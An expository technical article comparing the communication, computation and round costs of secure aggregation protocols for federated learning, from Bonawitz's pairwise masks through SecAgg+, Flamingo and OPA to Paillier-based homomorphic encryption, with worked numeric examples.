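# Communication and computation costs of secure aggregation for large model updates: how the number of rounds trades off against vector size

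## What secure aggregation computes and how its costs are counted

Secure aggregation is a family of cryptographic protocols that let a server learn the sum of numbers held by many parties without learning what any one party contributed. Its main use is federated learning, which trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) lists Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's QuickType keyboard among the early products that used federated learning.

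In each training iteration, the server sends the current model to a selection of clients. Each client trains the model for a few steps on its own data, then subtracts the model it received from the trained model. The difference is the client's update, a vector with one entry per model parameter. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the model and starts the next iteration.

The clients may be devices or institutions, which place different demands on a protocol. In the cross-device setting, Avent and colleagues put the population at a million to ten billion devices, of which 50 to 5,000 take part in any one iteration, and the model takes 500 to 10,000 iterations to converge. They expect 5% or more of the participants to drop out because a battery runs low or a connection fails. In the cross-silo setting, the clients are typically 2 to 100 hospitals, banks or data centres that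 are nearly always online. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) points out that institutions can also connect directly to one another more easily than phones can. Messages between phones have to go through the server. The best-known production systems are cross-device, according to *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025), an interview study with cross-silo practitioners.

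### Why the server should see only the sum

A client's update can reveal much of its raw data, even if the data never leaves the client's device. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (2026) traces how attacks that recover data from updates began with images and later moved to text. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent one. When a layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix, the gradient for that matrix is a product of two matrices, one of which consists of the inputs. Every column of the gradient is therefore a linear combination of the client's token vectors, and the attack searches for tokens whose vectors lie in the space those columns span.

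On Gemma-3-4B-IT, a language model with about four billion parameters, Kalikman and colleagues recovered 16-token passages with a score of 98.8% on ROUGE-1, which measures how many tokens the reconstruction shares with the original. With eight passages in the batch, the score was still 92.2%. When they added noise that left the model's accuracy on a question-answering test largely intact, the attack still scored 71% on a single passage, but only 19% on a batch of eight. These experiments used single gradients on very small batches, so they provide little evidence about clients that train for many steps before reporting. The results do suggest that summing helps because text becomes harder to recover as more of it goes into one gradient, and a sum over hundreds of clients combines far more text than a batch of eight.

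Each of n clients holds a vector x_i with L entries, and the server should learn the sum x_1 + x_2 + … + x_n and nothing else about any x_i. The cryptography works on whole numbers, so each client first rounds its entries to b-bit integers. Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues (2026) found in *DISAGG* that this rounding causes negligible loss in model quality when the range of integers is 2^32 or more. The same protocol can compute a weighted average. Each client multiplies its update by its number of training examples and appends that number as an extra entry, and the server divides the sum of the weighted updates by the total number of examples.

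No secure aggregation protocol can hide what the sum itself reveals. If the server colludes with all clients but one, it can subtract their vectors from the sum to recover the last one. Even without collusion, the sum may reveal something about individual vectors. Engineers often combine secure aggregation with differential privacy, which limits this leakage by adding calibrated noise to the result.

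The attacks a protocol must withstand depend on how the parties may behave. A semi-honest (or "honest-but-curious") party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees. A malicious party may deviate in any way. For example, a malicious server could give clients conflicting information about who has dropped out. Most analyses allow the server to pool its knowledge with some fraction of the clients. Proofs against malicious parties usually cover only privacy. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), whose *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* describes the protocol that most later work starts from, state that a malicious client can still spoil the sum by submitting absurd values.

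### Six costs

Client upload is the number of bytes a client sends in one aggregation. Dividing it by the size of the unprotected update gives the expansion factor, the figure authors quote most. Comparing these factors requires care because the size of the unprotected update depends on how many bits each entry uses. Emmaka and Tran (2025), in *One-Shot Secure Aggregation*, report a factor of about 12 for their protocol Hyb-Agg, based on an upload of 6.3 MB for 65,536 entries of 64 bits each. With 16-bit entries, the same upload would give a factor of 48, though a designer might well choose smaller encryption parameters in that case.

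Client download covers the keys, participant lists and encrypted messages that the server passes on. Clients also download the model, but they do so under every protocol, so it is left out of the comparison.

Client and server computation need to be counted separately because a phone has much less computing capacity to spare than a data centre. Several designs move work between client and server.

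Many protocols use a small group of m clients or servers to help the server remove the protection from the sum. Different authors call them decryptors, aggregators or a committee; here they are called the "helper committee". Their load is easy to miss because a protocol can place little load on ordinary clients but a lot on each helper. Helpers also add to the server's load, because the server has to relay their messages. If n clients each send a share of some secret to m helpers, the server forwards n·m encrypted messages per aggregation. In *NFSA*, Zhou (2026) built a protocol mainly to eliminate that traffic.

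The sixth cost is the number of rounds, or how many times the server must send messages and wait for replies. Even a round with tiny messages takes time, because the server has to wait for slow clients or give up on them. Counting rounds is less straightforward than it sounds and requires explaining the tools first.

### The tools

Suppose two clients hold the numbers 5 and 7, and the server should learn 12.

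The simplest protection is to add a random mask modulo a fixed number, say 16, so that results wrap around after 15. Suppose the two clients have inputs 5 and 7 and agree on the mask 10. The first client adds the mask and sends 5 + 10 = 15. The second subtracts it and sends 7 − 10 = −3, which is 13 modulo 16. The server adds 15 and 13 to get 28, which is 12 modulo 16, the sum of the two inputs. This is called a pairwise mask, and it cancels because one client adds it and the other subtracts it. Someone who sees only the 15 learns nothing about the 5, because for every possible input from 0 to 15 there is exactly one mask that would have produced 15. This scheme is the one-time pad, and it is secure even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Each mask must be used only once, because if the first client used 10 again in the next iteration, the server could subtract one message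 from the other and see exactly how the input had changed.

A mask for a whole update has to be as long as the update. For about a million entries (2^20) at 26 bits each, each pair of clients would have to agree on 3.4 MB. With a pseudorandom generator, they need to share only a short random seed of, say, 32 bytes, which each client expands into a long sequence that no feasible computation can tell from true randomness. A toy generator multiplies by 5, adds 3 and reduces modulo 16: the seed 7 gives 6, 1, 8, 11 and so on. That sequence is easy to predict, so real protocols use ciphers such as AES or ChaCha20. Sharing seeds reduces communication but adds computation. In the prototype that Bonawitz and colleagues measured, expanding seeds took almost all the computing time.

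Two phones can agree on a seed using Diffie–Hellman key agreement, even though the server carries all their messages. For example, suppose the public numbers are 23 and 5. The first client picks a secret 6 and publishes 5^6 mod 23 = 8. The second picks 15 and publishes 5^15 mod 23 = 19. The first then computes 19^6 mod 23, the second computes 8^15 mod 23, and both get 2. The server receives 8 and 19, but with numbers of realistic size it cannot feasibly compute the shared value from them. However, a malicious server could replace each client's public key with one of its own before passing it on. Protocols against malicious servers therefore need some trusted directory of keys, or at least a server that behaves honestly during this first exchange.

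Masks that cancel in pairs leave a problem when one of the pair vanishes. Shamir secret sharing is the usual remedy. The owner of a secret hides it as the constant term of a random polynomial and gives each helper the value at one point. To share 5 among three helpers so that any two can recover it, take the line 5 + 3X modulo 17. The shares at X = 1, 2, 3 are 8, 11 and 14. Two points fix a line, so the first two helpers recover 2·8 − 11 = 5. One point fixes nothing, and a lone helper can draw a line through its share from every possible secret. (Bonawitz and colleagues call a scheme t-out-of-n when t shares suffice. Ma, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Flamingo*, define their threshold so that recovery takes one share more, which matters when comparing parameters.)

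Shamir sharing is also additive. If the 7 is shared with the line 7 + 6X, the helpers get 13, 2 and 8. Each helper adds its two shares, which gives 4, 13 and 5. These are shares of the sum: 2·4 − 13 = −5, or 12 modulo 17. The helpers have therefore added two secrets without any of them knowing either one. Additive sharing is simpler still. It splits a secret into random parts that sum to it, such as 5 = 14 + 8 modulo 17, but every part is needed to recover the secret. In both kinds, a share is as long as the secret, so sharing a 32-byte key adds almost nothing to the upload, while sharing a whole update multiplies its size. Packing, which here means hiding several entries in one polynomial, reduces the upload because each share covers all of those entries.

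The last tool is additively homomorphic encryption, in which adding ciphertexts adds the messages inside. A toy version works modulo 1,000 with the secret key 7. To encrypt x, the sender picks a fresh random number a, computes 7a + 50x plus a small error, and sends the result along with a. With a = 214 and error 2, the message 5 becomes the pair (214, 750). With a = 631 and error −1, the message 7 becomes (631, 766). The server adds the pairs and gets (845, 516). The key holder computes 516 − 7·845, which is 601 modulo 1,000, then divides by 50 and rounds 12.02 to 12. The errors make real schemes of this type secure. They also add up, so the factor of 50 has to leave room for them. That room adds bytes, and here a number below 16 becomes two numbers below 1,000. Real schemes reduce this overhead by packing thousands of entries into one ciphertext.

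The key holder in this example could also have decrypted the first pair alone and read the 5. Avent and colleagues therefore ask who should hold the key when federated learning uses homomorphic encryption. The server must not have it. Either an outside party that never colludes with the server holds the key, or the clients each hold a piece and have to cooperate to decrypt.

### How many bits a sum needs

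In the toy example the modulus was 16 and the sum 12. Had the inputs been 9 and 10, the server would have read 3 instead of 19. The modulus has to exceed the largest possible sum. An entry of b bits is at most 2^b − 1, so n clients can reach n(2^b − 1), and the modulus R must be at least

R = n(2^b − 1) + 1.

A number below R takes log2(R) bits, rounded up, which is about b + log2(n). A masked entry looks like a random number below R, so the client has to send all of those bits even if its own entry is small. With b = 16 and n = 1,024, R is 67,107,841, just under 2^26. Each masked entry therefore takes 26 bits instead of 16, an increase by a factor of 1.625, not counting keys and shares. The table gives the bits per masked entry and the resulting factor for other cases.

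| Bits per plain entry | 64 clients | 1,024 clients | 16,384 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14 bits, 1.75× | 18 bits, 2.25× | 22 bits, 2.75× |
| 16 | 22 bits, 1.38× | 26 bits, 1.63× | 30 bits, 1.88× |
| 32 | 38 bits, 1.19× | 42 bits, 1.31× | 46 bits, 1.44× |

Doubling the number of clients adds one bit to each masked entry, whatever the precision. The extra bits increase the update's size proportionally more when its entries are already small. With 1,024 clients, going from 16-bit to 8-bit entries halves the plain update but shrinks the masked one by only 31%, from 26 bits per entry to 18.

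Bonawitz and colleagues give an expansion of 1.73 for 1,024 clients and 2^20 entries of 16 bits. The vector with its overflow bits accounts for 1.625, and keys and shares account for the other 0.11. They count keys and shares in both directions; for upload alone, their formula gives about 1.67. With 16,384 clients and the same vector, the expansion is 3.62, nearly half of it from keys and shares. With 2^24 entries, it falls to 1.98, of which the vector with its overflow bits accounts for 1.875. A long enough vector therefore makes the expansion from keys and shares negligible but does not reduce the expansion from overflow bits.

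### What counts as a round

Bonawitz and colleagues describe their protocol as having four rounds when all parties are semi-honest and five when the server may be malicious. *OPA* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2024) gives the same protocol eight and ten. Both counts are correct, because Bonawitz and colleagues count round trips, while *OPA* counts each one-way transmission that one group must receive from another before continuing. Emmaka and Tran say "about five". Ma and colleagues use "round" for a whole training iteration and call an exchange with the server a "step".

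Round counts are even harder to compare for the newer "one-shot" protocols. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou say that in OPA (One-shot Private Aggregation) each client and each committee member speaks once. That is true, but counted in one-way steps, the measure that gave Bonawitz and colleagues eight, an OPA aggregation has four: the server's opening message, the clients' upload, the forwarding to the committee and the committee's answer. Mehmood and colleagues advertise a single upload per iteration for their protocol DisAgg but describe it in three rounds: the clients send public keys, the clients send encrypted shares of their updates, and the helpers return partial sums. A footnote explains that the one-shot label leaves out the key exchange. Emmaka and Tran list one round for Hyb-Agg in their comparison table but "three communication rounds" in their introduction. They may be counting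 the three phases of their description (key set-up, encryption and recovery), although recovery happens entirely on the server.

From here on, following Mehmood and colleagues, a round is one exchange in which the server sends an instruction and clients reply. Exchanges that involve only the helpers also count as rounds, as does a key exchange that the protocol repeats for every aggregation. A set-up whose keys serve many aggregations is counted separately. The number of times an ordinary client must send a message is also counted separately, and a client that sends a single message and may then leave is called a one-shot client.

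| Protocol | Authors' own count | Rounds per aggregation | Messages from an ordinary client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonawitz and colleagues, semi-honest | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Bonawitz and colleagues, malicious | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| OPA | 1 per client, 1 per committee member | 2 | 1 |
| DisAgg | 3, with a "single upload" | 3 | 2, or 1 if the server already has its key |
| Hyb-Agg | 1 or 3 | 1, after key set-up | 1 |

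OPA uses a second round to prevent what Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou call the residual attack. If the server could decode the sum for any subset of clients from their messages alone, it could compute the sum with and without a given client and subtract to find that client's input. OPA's committee prevents this by answering for only one set of clients per aggregation. Hyb-Agg does without a committee because its masks cancel only when every client's message has arrived, so the server cannot decode the sum for a smaller subset. For the same reason, a single dropout prevents the server from recovering the sum. Emmaka and Tran ran their experiments with no dropouts and propose to handle them later by secret-sharing the mask seeds, which would add communication.

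## The case for several rounds: pairwise masks

Unlike Hyb-Agg, Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol can still deliver a sum when clients drop out. They built it for phones, which frequently go offline and often have metered data plans, and aimed for at most twice the communication of sending the updates unprotected.

The best argument for the four rounds in the semi-honest version of the pairwise-mask protocol is that each client sends a long message, its masked update, only in the third round. Its other messages contain keys and shares of keys, and their length does not depend on the size of the model. With 1,024 clients and 2^20 entries of 16 bits, the masked update takes 3.4 MB. The client's other messages total 98 KB, and it downloads 131 KB of keys and shares. Removing one of the other three rounds would therefore save the client time but very little data transfer.

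### Four rounds with three clients

Suppose clients A, B and C hold the numbers 5, 7 and 2 and calculate modulo 16. Each number is one entry of a client's update, and the clients use the same keys for all L entries. They share their secrets so that any two clients can recover the secrets.

In the first round, each client generates two Diffie–Hellman key pairs and sends the public keys to the server, which forwards them to the other clients. One pair produces masks, and the other encrypts messages between clients. The pairs have to be separate because the server may later reconstruct a client's private masking key, and if that key also protected the client's messages, the server could read them.

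In the second round, each client picks a random seed for a "self-mask", an extra mask that no other client subtracts. It splits this seed and its private masking key into Shamir shares, with one share of each for every client, then encrypts the shares and sends them through the server.

In the third round, the clients compute their masks and send their masked inputs. Say the pairwise masks are 10 for A and B, 3 for A and C, and 6 for B and C, and the self-masks are 4 for A, 9 for B and 1 for C. A adds both of its pairwise masks and sends 5 + 4 + 10 + 3 = 22, which is 6 modulo 16. B subtracts the mask it shares with A, adds the one it shares with C, and sends 7 + 9 − 10 + 6 = 12. C should send 2 + 1 − 3 − 6 = −6, which is 10 modulo 16, but its connection fails.

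The server adds 6 and 12 and gets 2 modulo 16. The mask between A and B cancels, but the two self-masks remain in the sum. The pairwise masks 3 and 6 also remain, because C never sent the vector that would have cancelled them.

In the fourth round, the server tells A and B which clients' inputs have arrived. They reply with their shares of C's private masking key and of the self-mask seeds of A and B. The server reconstructs C's key, combines it with the public keys of A and B, and recomputes the pairwise masks 3 and 6. It then reconstructs the seeds and recomputes the self-masks 4 and 9 from them. It subtracts all four masks from 2 and gets −20, which is 12 modulo 16, the sum of 5 and 7.

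These rounds are hard to merge because each depends on the one before. A client cannot encrypt shares for the others until it has their public keys. It should not use a pairwise mask until it knows that its partner has shared the key needed to remove that mask. No one knows which secrets the server needs until the deadline for sending vectors has passed.

With secret sharing, recovering from a dropout takes one round as long as t clients answer, where t is the number of shares needed to recover a secret. Without it, A and B could tell the server the seeds they share with C, but if B dropped out before answering, the server would also need A's seed for B. Bonawitz and colleagues point out that such a recovery could take as many rounds as there are clients.

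A higher threshold t protects against larger groups of clients colluding with the server but tolerates fewer dropouts. The server can finish if at least t clients last until the fourth round, so up to n − t may drop out. The privacy proof for semi-honest parties requires that fewer than t clients pool their knowledge with the server.

### Why pairwise masks are not enough

Without self-masks, C's masked input would have been 2 − 3 − 6 = −7, or 9 modulo 16. If C was merely slow, this 9 might reach the server just after the fourth round. By then the server would have recomputed the 3 and the 6 to repair the sum. It could add them to the 9 to get 18, which is 2 modulo 16, and so learn C's private input.

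This can happen even if everyone behaves honestly. A dishonest server could cause it on purpose by declaring C offline while holding C's message, an attack that the survey *SoK* (2026) also describes.

With the self-mask, C's late message is 10. Adding 3 and 6 gives 19, or 3 modulo 16, which is C's input plus an unknown self-mask. To recover the input, the server would also need C's self-mask seed. But honest clients release shares of either the seed or the masking key for each client, and for C they have already released shares of the masking key. The version for malicious servers adds a consistency-check round so that the server cannot tell some clients that C is online and others that it is offline.

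### What a client sends and receives

Bonawitz and colleagues give each client's communication, in both directions, as

2n·a_K + (5n − 4)·a_S + L·⌈log2 R⌉ bits.

Here a_K is the number of bits in a public key and a_S is the number of bits in a secret share. As before, n is the number of clients, L is the number of entries and R is the modulus. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of bits.

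The terms follow from the four rounds. A client sends two public keys and receives two from each of the n − 1 other clients, which makes 2n keys. It also sends two encrypted shares to each of the other clients and receives two from each, which makes 4(n − 1) shares. In the last round it sends the server n shares, one for each client, which brings the number of shares to 5n − 4. The remaining term is the masked vector.

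With 256 bits for both keys and shares, the first two terms add up to 256(7n − 4) bits. Dividing everything by the L·b bits of the plain update gives the expansion factor:

⌈log2 R⌉/b + 256(7n − 4)/(L·b).

The table applies the formula to the three cases with 16-bit entries that Bonawitz and colleagues report.

| Clients | Entries | Keys and shares | Masked vector | Plain update | Expansion factor |
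|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2^20 | 0.23 MB | 3.41 MB | 2.10 MB | 1.73 |
| 16,384 | 2^20 | 3.67 MB | 3.93 MB | 2.10 MB | 3.62 |
| 16,384 | 2^24 | 3.67 MB | 62.9 MB | 33.6 MB | 1.98 |

The update is sixteen times as long in the third row as in the second, but the keys and shares stay at 3.67 MB, so their contribution to the factor falls from 1.75 to 0.11.

For 16-bit entries, keys and shares add about 112·n/L to the factor. To keep this below 0.1, an update needs more than about 1,100 entries per participating client, or 1.1 million entries for 1,000 clients. The protocol is a poor fit for short vectors because the keys and shares can outweigh the update itself. With 1,000 clients and 16,384 entries, they would take nearly seven times as many bytes as the plain update.

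A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the Diffie–Hellman step, and the lattice-based replacements have larger keys, as *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation for Real-Time Threat Intelligence* (2026) notes. Larger keys raise a_K and therefore the part of the cost that depends on n, but not the part that depends on L.

### The cost of dropouts

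The server does most of the extra computation when clients drop out. Bonawitz and colleagues timed a single-threaded Java prototype on vectors of 100,000 entries, each 24 bits long. With 1,000 clients, each client needed about 1.7 seconds of computation, and dropouts hardly changed that. The server's time rose from 4.9 seconds with no dropouts to 180.9 seconds when 10% of clients dropped out and 413.8 seconds when 30% did. These figures exclude network delay. A test between data centres with 1,000 clients took about 28 seconds, partly because of that delay.

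The increase comes from the number of masks that the server has to recompute. Let d be the number of clients that drop out after sharing their keys but before sending their vectors. The server has to remove one self-mask for each of the n − d survivors. Each dropped client also shared a pairwise mask with every survivor, so d(n − d) pairwise masks remain in the sum. In total, the server expands

(n − d) + d(n − d) = (n − d)(d + 1)

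seeds, each into a full vector of L entries. Masks between two survivors cancel without any work, and masks between two dropped clients never reach the server.

| Clients | Dropouts | Seeds to expand | Time for unmasking | Total server time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0% | 500 | 1.3 s | 2.0 s |
| 500 | 10% | 22,950 | 61.6 s | 62.2 s |
| 500 | 30% | 52,850 | 142.8 s | 143.4 s |
| 1,000 | 0% | 1,000 | 3.3 s | 4.9 s |
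| 1,000 | 10% | 90,900 | 179.3 s | 180.9 s |
| 1,000 | 30% | 210,700 | 412.4 s | 413.8 s |

The seed count fits the measured unmasking times well when the number of clients stays the same. Going from 10% to 30% dropouts multiplies the number of seeds by 2.3, and the unmasking time rose by the same factor with both 500 and 1,000 clients. The count fits less well when the number of clients changes. Doubling the clients to 1,000 quadruples the seeds at 10% dropouts, but the time rose only 2.9-fold.

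Bonawitz and colleagues had clients fail at the moment that creates the most work for the server. A client that fails before sharing its keys leaves no masks to remove, and one that fails after sending its vector counts as a survivor. A real server could also divide the seeds among many processors, since each seed can be expanded independently. Even so, the total work grows with n², because a fixed dropout rate makes d proportional to n. It also grows with L, so each dropout takes more work to handle when the model is larger.

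### Fewer neighbours

In this design, every client shares a mask with every other client. Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues (2020) showed in *Secure Single-Server Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* that each client needs to exchange keys, masks and shares with only k neighbours, where k grows with the logarithm of n. Later authors call this protocol SecAgg+. The rest of the protocol stays much the same, and in the semi-honest version the server can choose the neighbours.

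The masks that neighbours share have to connect all the clients, directly or through other clients. If four clients formed two separate pairs, each with its own mask, the masks would cancel within each pair and the server would learn two sums of two inputs instead of one sum of four. The honest clients therefore have to stay connected even after some clients have dropped out and the server has learned the masks of those that collude with it.

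Each client's neighbours also hold the shares of its secrets. At least t of them must stay online so that the server can recover the secret it needs. Fewer than t must collude with the server, because otherwise it could recover both secrets and remove all of the client's masks. When neighbours are chosen at random, the chance that a given client's neighbours violate either condition shrinks exponentially as k grows. A value of k proportional to log n is therefore enough to make it likely that both conditions hold for all n clients.

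In 2017, Bonawitz and colleagues had suggested giving each client fewer neighbours, but left the idea to later work. They warned that a malicious server knows which clients share masks and could isolate a client by falsely claiming that chosen others had dropped out.

Choi, Sohn and colleagues (2020), in *Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning*, arrived independently at a similar design. They connect each pair of clients at random with a fixed probability. Their analysis requires about √(n log n) neighbours, more than SecAgg+ needs, but in their experiments the protocol still used only 20–30% of the resources of the original. They also compare how the costs of the original protocol and SecAgg+ grow, leaving out constant factors:

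| Cost | Every client is a neighbour | SecAgg+ |
|---|---|---|
| Client communication | n + L | log n + L |
| Server communication | n² + nL | n log n + nL |
| Client computation | n² + nL | log² n + L log n |
| Server computation | n²L | nL log n + n log² n |

Sparse neighbourhoods reduce the communication for keys and shares but do not change the L and nL terms, because every client still sends one masked vector. The saving in server traffic is large when there are many clients. With 16,384 clients and 256-bit shares, the server relays about 17 GB of encrypted shares per aggregation in the original protocol, which would fall to about 105 MB if each client had 100 neighbours.

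According to Bell and colleagues, the semi-honest version can handle a billion clients with the same communication and computation per client as the original needed for a thousand. Protection against a more hostile server requires more neighbours. Their example has 10,000 clients, of which up to 5% are corrupt and up to another 5% drop out. Each client communicates with 300 others (3%), and its input is guaranteed to be summed with those of at least 5,000 others. Replacing n with k + 1 in the communication formula gives about 67 KB of keys and shares per client, before signatures, instead of 2.2 MB.

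Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023), an overlapping team, later measured the protocol in *ACORN* for 1,000 clients and 2^18 entries. When up to 5% of clients are corrupt and up to 5% drop out, client communication is 1,030 KB, against 705 KB for the plain update, an expansion factor of 1.46. The masked entries take 32 bits each, or 1,024 KB in total, which leaves about 6 KB for keys and shares, compared with about 220 KB under the original formula. When up to a third of the clients may be corrupt and another third may drop out, client communication rises only to 1,062 KB.

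Computation falls as well. Each client expands k + 1 seeds instead of n. The server has to remove a dropped client's masks only from the vectors of its surviving neighbours, so it expands about (n − d)(1 + dk/n) seeds instead of (n − d)(d + 1). With 1,000 clients, 40 neighbours each and 10% dropouts, that is about 4,500 seeds instead of 90,900.

That is still a lot of work when the vectors are long. For 10,000 clients, 2^20 entries and 10% dropouts, Bell, Gascón and colleagues found that the server needed 1,650 seconds on one processor thread of a laptop to recover and remove the masks. They reduced this to 10.3 seconds by keeping the pairwise seeds but changing how clients turn them into masks. Each seed expands into a short key of a few thousand numbers. A client adds its keys together and expands the sum once into a mask of L entries. This works because expanding the sum of the keys gives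 the sum of their masks, apart from small errors. The server can likewise combine the leftover keys before it computes a full-length mask.

With 500 clients and 2^20 entries of 16 bits, the change cut a client's masking time from 1.06 seconds to 0.13 seconds. Communication in the 1,000-client example rose from 1,030 KB to 1,111 KB. Most of the extra computation that dropouts caused in the 2017 measurements therefore comes from expanding each seed separately to the full length of the update, and is not inherent in pairwise seeds.

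Recent systems still build on SecAgg+. Flower, an open-source framework for federated learning, covers both it and the original protocol in its documentation, *Secure Aggregation Protocols*, which describes the original as a special case of SecAgg+. Rajabi and Toorani (2026), in *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data*, used Flower to simulate 10, 40 and 70 hospitals training on recordings of brain activity. They built a semi-honest version of SecAgg+ and three variants with added safeguards, one of which adds only a check on the server's sum. The plain semi-honest version had the lowest overhead of the four.

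Sparse neighbourhoods save little with so few clients. Even if all 70 hospitals shared masks with one another, the formula gives only about 16 KB of keys and shares per hospital. Rajabi and Toorani round each model entry to 22 bits and calculate modulo 2^32, which leaves enough room to add 70 such values without overflow. A masked entry is then no larger than a 32-bit floating-point number, though it is less precise.

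### Reusing the set-up

SecAgg+ makes the key and share messages smaller, but clients still have to repeat the whole exchange in every training iteration because they cannot safely reuse their old keys. Suppose client C drops out of one iteration, so the server reconstructs its private masking key. In the next iteration C stays online, and the server recovers its self-mask seed, as it does for every survivor. If C's masking key has not changed, the server can remove all of C's masks and read its update.

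Ma and colleagues solved this problem in Flamingo by giving each pair of neighbours a new mask seed for every iteration. The two clients derive a permanent shared secret from public keys in a registry. In each iteration, they feed this secret and the iteration number into a pseudorandom function, whose output looks random to anyone without the secret, and use the output as the seed for that iteration's mask. If a client drops out, the server learns only the seeds for that iteration and nothing about the permanent secrets or later masks.

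Flamingo also frees ordinary clients from the unmasking step. A committee of helpers generates a public encryption key during a one-time set-up. Each helper holds a share of the matching private key, and nobody ever assembles the whole key. A client encrypts its pairwise seeds under the public key, splits its self-mask seed into shares, and encrypts one share for each helper. It sends all of this with its masked vector and can then leave.

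The server asks the helpers to decrypt the pairwise seeds of dropped clients and the self-mask shares of survivors. The helpers first compare signed lists of who is online, so that the server cannot obtain both kinds of secret for the same client. An aggregation therefore takes three rounds, only one of which involves the ordinary clients. Clients can work out their neighbours from a public random string, so they need no extra exchange to find them.

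The encrypted seeds add little to the upload. Ma and colleagues report 64-byte ciphertexts, so a client with 40 neighbours and 60 helpers would send about 6 KB on top of its vector. Each helper's extra communication is larger. In tests with 1,000 clients and 16,000-entry vectors, it was slightly more than the size of one input vector. This load depends mainly on the number of clients, so it shrinks relative to the update as models grow. Flamingo also gives the helper role to a new random committee at regular intervals.

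In a simulator with realistic network delays, Ma and colleagues compared Flamingo with the version of SecAgg+ that protects against malicious servers, which takes six rounds. Flamingo was three times as fast for ten sums over 1,000 clients with vectors of 16,000 entries, even counting its one-time set-up and one change of committee. It also included more clients in each sum, because a client only had to stay online for one exchange.

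Flamingo took about 40 minutes to train a small neural network on Extended MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten characters, while SecAgg+ needed roughly 3.5 hours to reach the same accuracy. Each iteration had 128 clients, and each update had 8,000 entries. The advantage was similar in an experiment with updates of 500,000 entries, where Flamingo was 4.8 times as fast. Flamingo took 1.4 times as long as unprotected training in the first experiment and 1.7 times as long in the second.

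Most of this gain comes from less waiting. Total communication per aggregation was about the same for the two protocols, and Flamingo's server did more computation, taking 2.3 seconds in the final step compared with 0.8 for SecAgg+. But the server waited 10 seconds for replies whenever it contacted all the clients. On Extended MNIST, training converged after about 150 iterations, so SecAgg+'s six waits per iteration added up to 2.5 hours, most of its total time. A shorter deadline would reduce the time Flamingo saves per exchange, but more clients would miss the deadline.

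*Efficient Full-Stack Private Federated Deep Learning with Post-Quantum Security* (2025) presents *Beskar*, a system that also moves work out of the training iterations. Clients exchange keys with a few assisting nodes instead of with one another, and can then compute the masks for many iterations before training begins. The expansion work remains, but clients no longer have to do it while the server waits.

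Flamingo's savings depend on a stable population of clients, which the operator has to fix before training starts. All clients need a common random string from a trusted source and keys registered in a directory that the server cannot tamper with. The security proof assumes that the attacker chooses which clients to corrupt before the protocol begins, and the committee can function only if fewer than a third of its members are corrupt or offline. Ma and colleagues did not work out how new clients could join a training run, so a phone that registers halfway through has to wait for the next run.

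## The case for homomorphic encryption

With additively homomorphic encryption, a client needs only an encryption key to encrypt its update, whereas a Flamingo client needs registered keys, a set of neighbours and a working committee before it can mask its update. The client uploads the encrypted update and can then leave. The server adds up the ciphertexts it receives, and whoever holds the decryption key decrypts the total.

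With homomorphic encryption, the server doesn't have to correct for dropouts, because no client's ciphertext contains a mask that another client has to cancel. If 100 of 1,000 clients drop out, the server adds the remaining 900 ciphertexts, instead of expanding the 90,900 seeds that pairwise masks between all clients would require. In *FedML-HE*, Jin, Yao and colleagues (2023) prefer encryption to masking mainly because it handles dropouts this way and never requires clients to synchronise with one another.

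The server also does not have to learn the sum, which would leak a little information about the clients' data each time. It can send the encrypted total back to the clients, who decrypt it themselves. Morona-Mínguez, Pérez-González and Pedrouzo-Ulloa (2026), in *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation*, argue that this suits the cross-silo setting, where hospitals or banks want the model and the server only coordinates.

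Finally, the server can keep calculating on encrypted numbers. In FedML-HE, it multiplies each client's ciphertext by that client's weight, so clients do not need to know the weights. Kaynak, Bayramoglu and Sav (2026), in *HADES*, describe systems that go much further and keep the model encrypted throughout training, which can take from hours to days. They point out that encrypting only the aggregation step still gives every client the decrypted model, from which it can try to extract other clients' data. Masking has the same weakness.

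Homomorphic encryption makes uploads larger and requires more computation. The increase in upload size depends on the encryption scheme and on how many vector entries fit into one ciphertext.

### Paillier and batching

The Paillier scheme encrypts one whole number at a time. The key holder picks two large primes, keeps them secret and publishes their product P. To encrypt x, a client picks a random number r and computes

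(1 + P)^x · r^P mod P².

With the primes 5 and 7, P is 35 and P² is 1,225. The message 5 encrypts to 718 with r = 2, and the message 7 encrypts to 1,097 with r = 3. The server multiplies the two ciphertexts and gets 1,196 modulo 1,225. Multiplication adds the exponents, so the result is an encryption of 5 + 7.

To decrypt, the key holder needs the smallest number that both 5 − 1 and 7 − 1 divide, which is 12. Raising 1,196 to the 12th power modulo 1,225 gives 141, or 1 + 4·35. The key holder multiplies the 4 by 3, the inverse of 12 modulo 35, and gets the plaintext, 12.

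A ciphertext can be any number up to P² − 1 (*Trading Off Privacy, Utility and Efficiency in Federated Learning*, 2022), so it is twice as long as P, however small the message. If P has 3,072 bits, a common choice, every ciphertext takes 768 bytes. Encrypting each 16-bit entry separately would make the update 384 times as large.

BatchCrypt, a cross-silo system from 2020, reduces this waste by rounding entries to short integers and writing many of them side by side in one message. For example, in decimal digits, a client with entries 5 and 2 would encrypt 0502, and one with 7 and 9 would encrypt 0709. The sum is 1211, which the key holder reads as 12 and 11.

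As with masks, each entry needs extra bits so that the sum doesn't overflow. With 1,024 clients, a 16-bit entry needs 26 bits, so 118 entries fit into a 3,072-bit message. Each entry then takes up 6.5 bytes when encrypted, an expansion factor of 3.25. Better packing cannot bring the factor much lower, because the ciphertext is always twice as long as the message.

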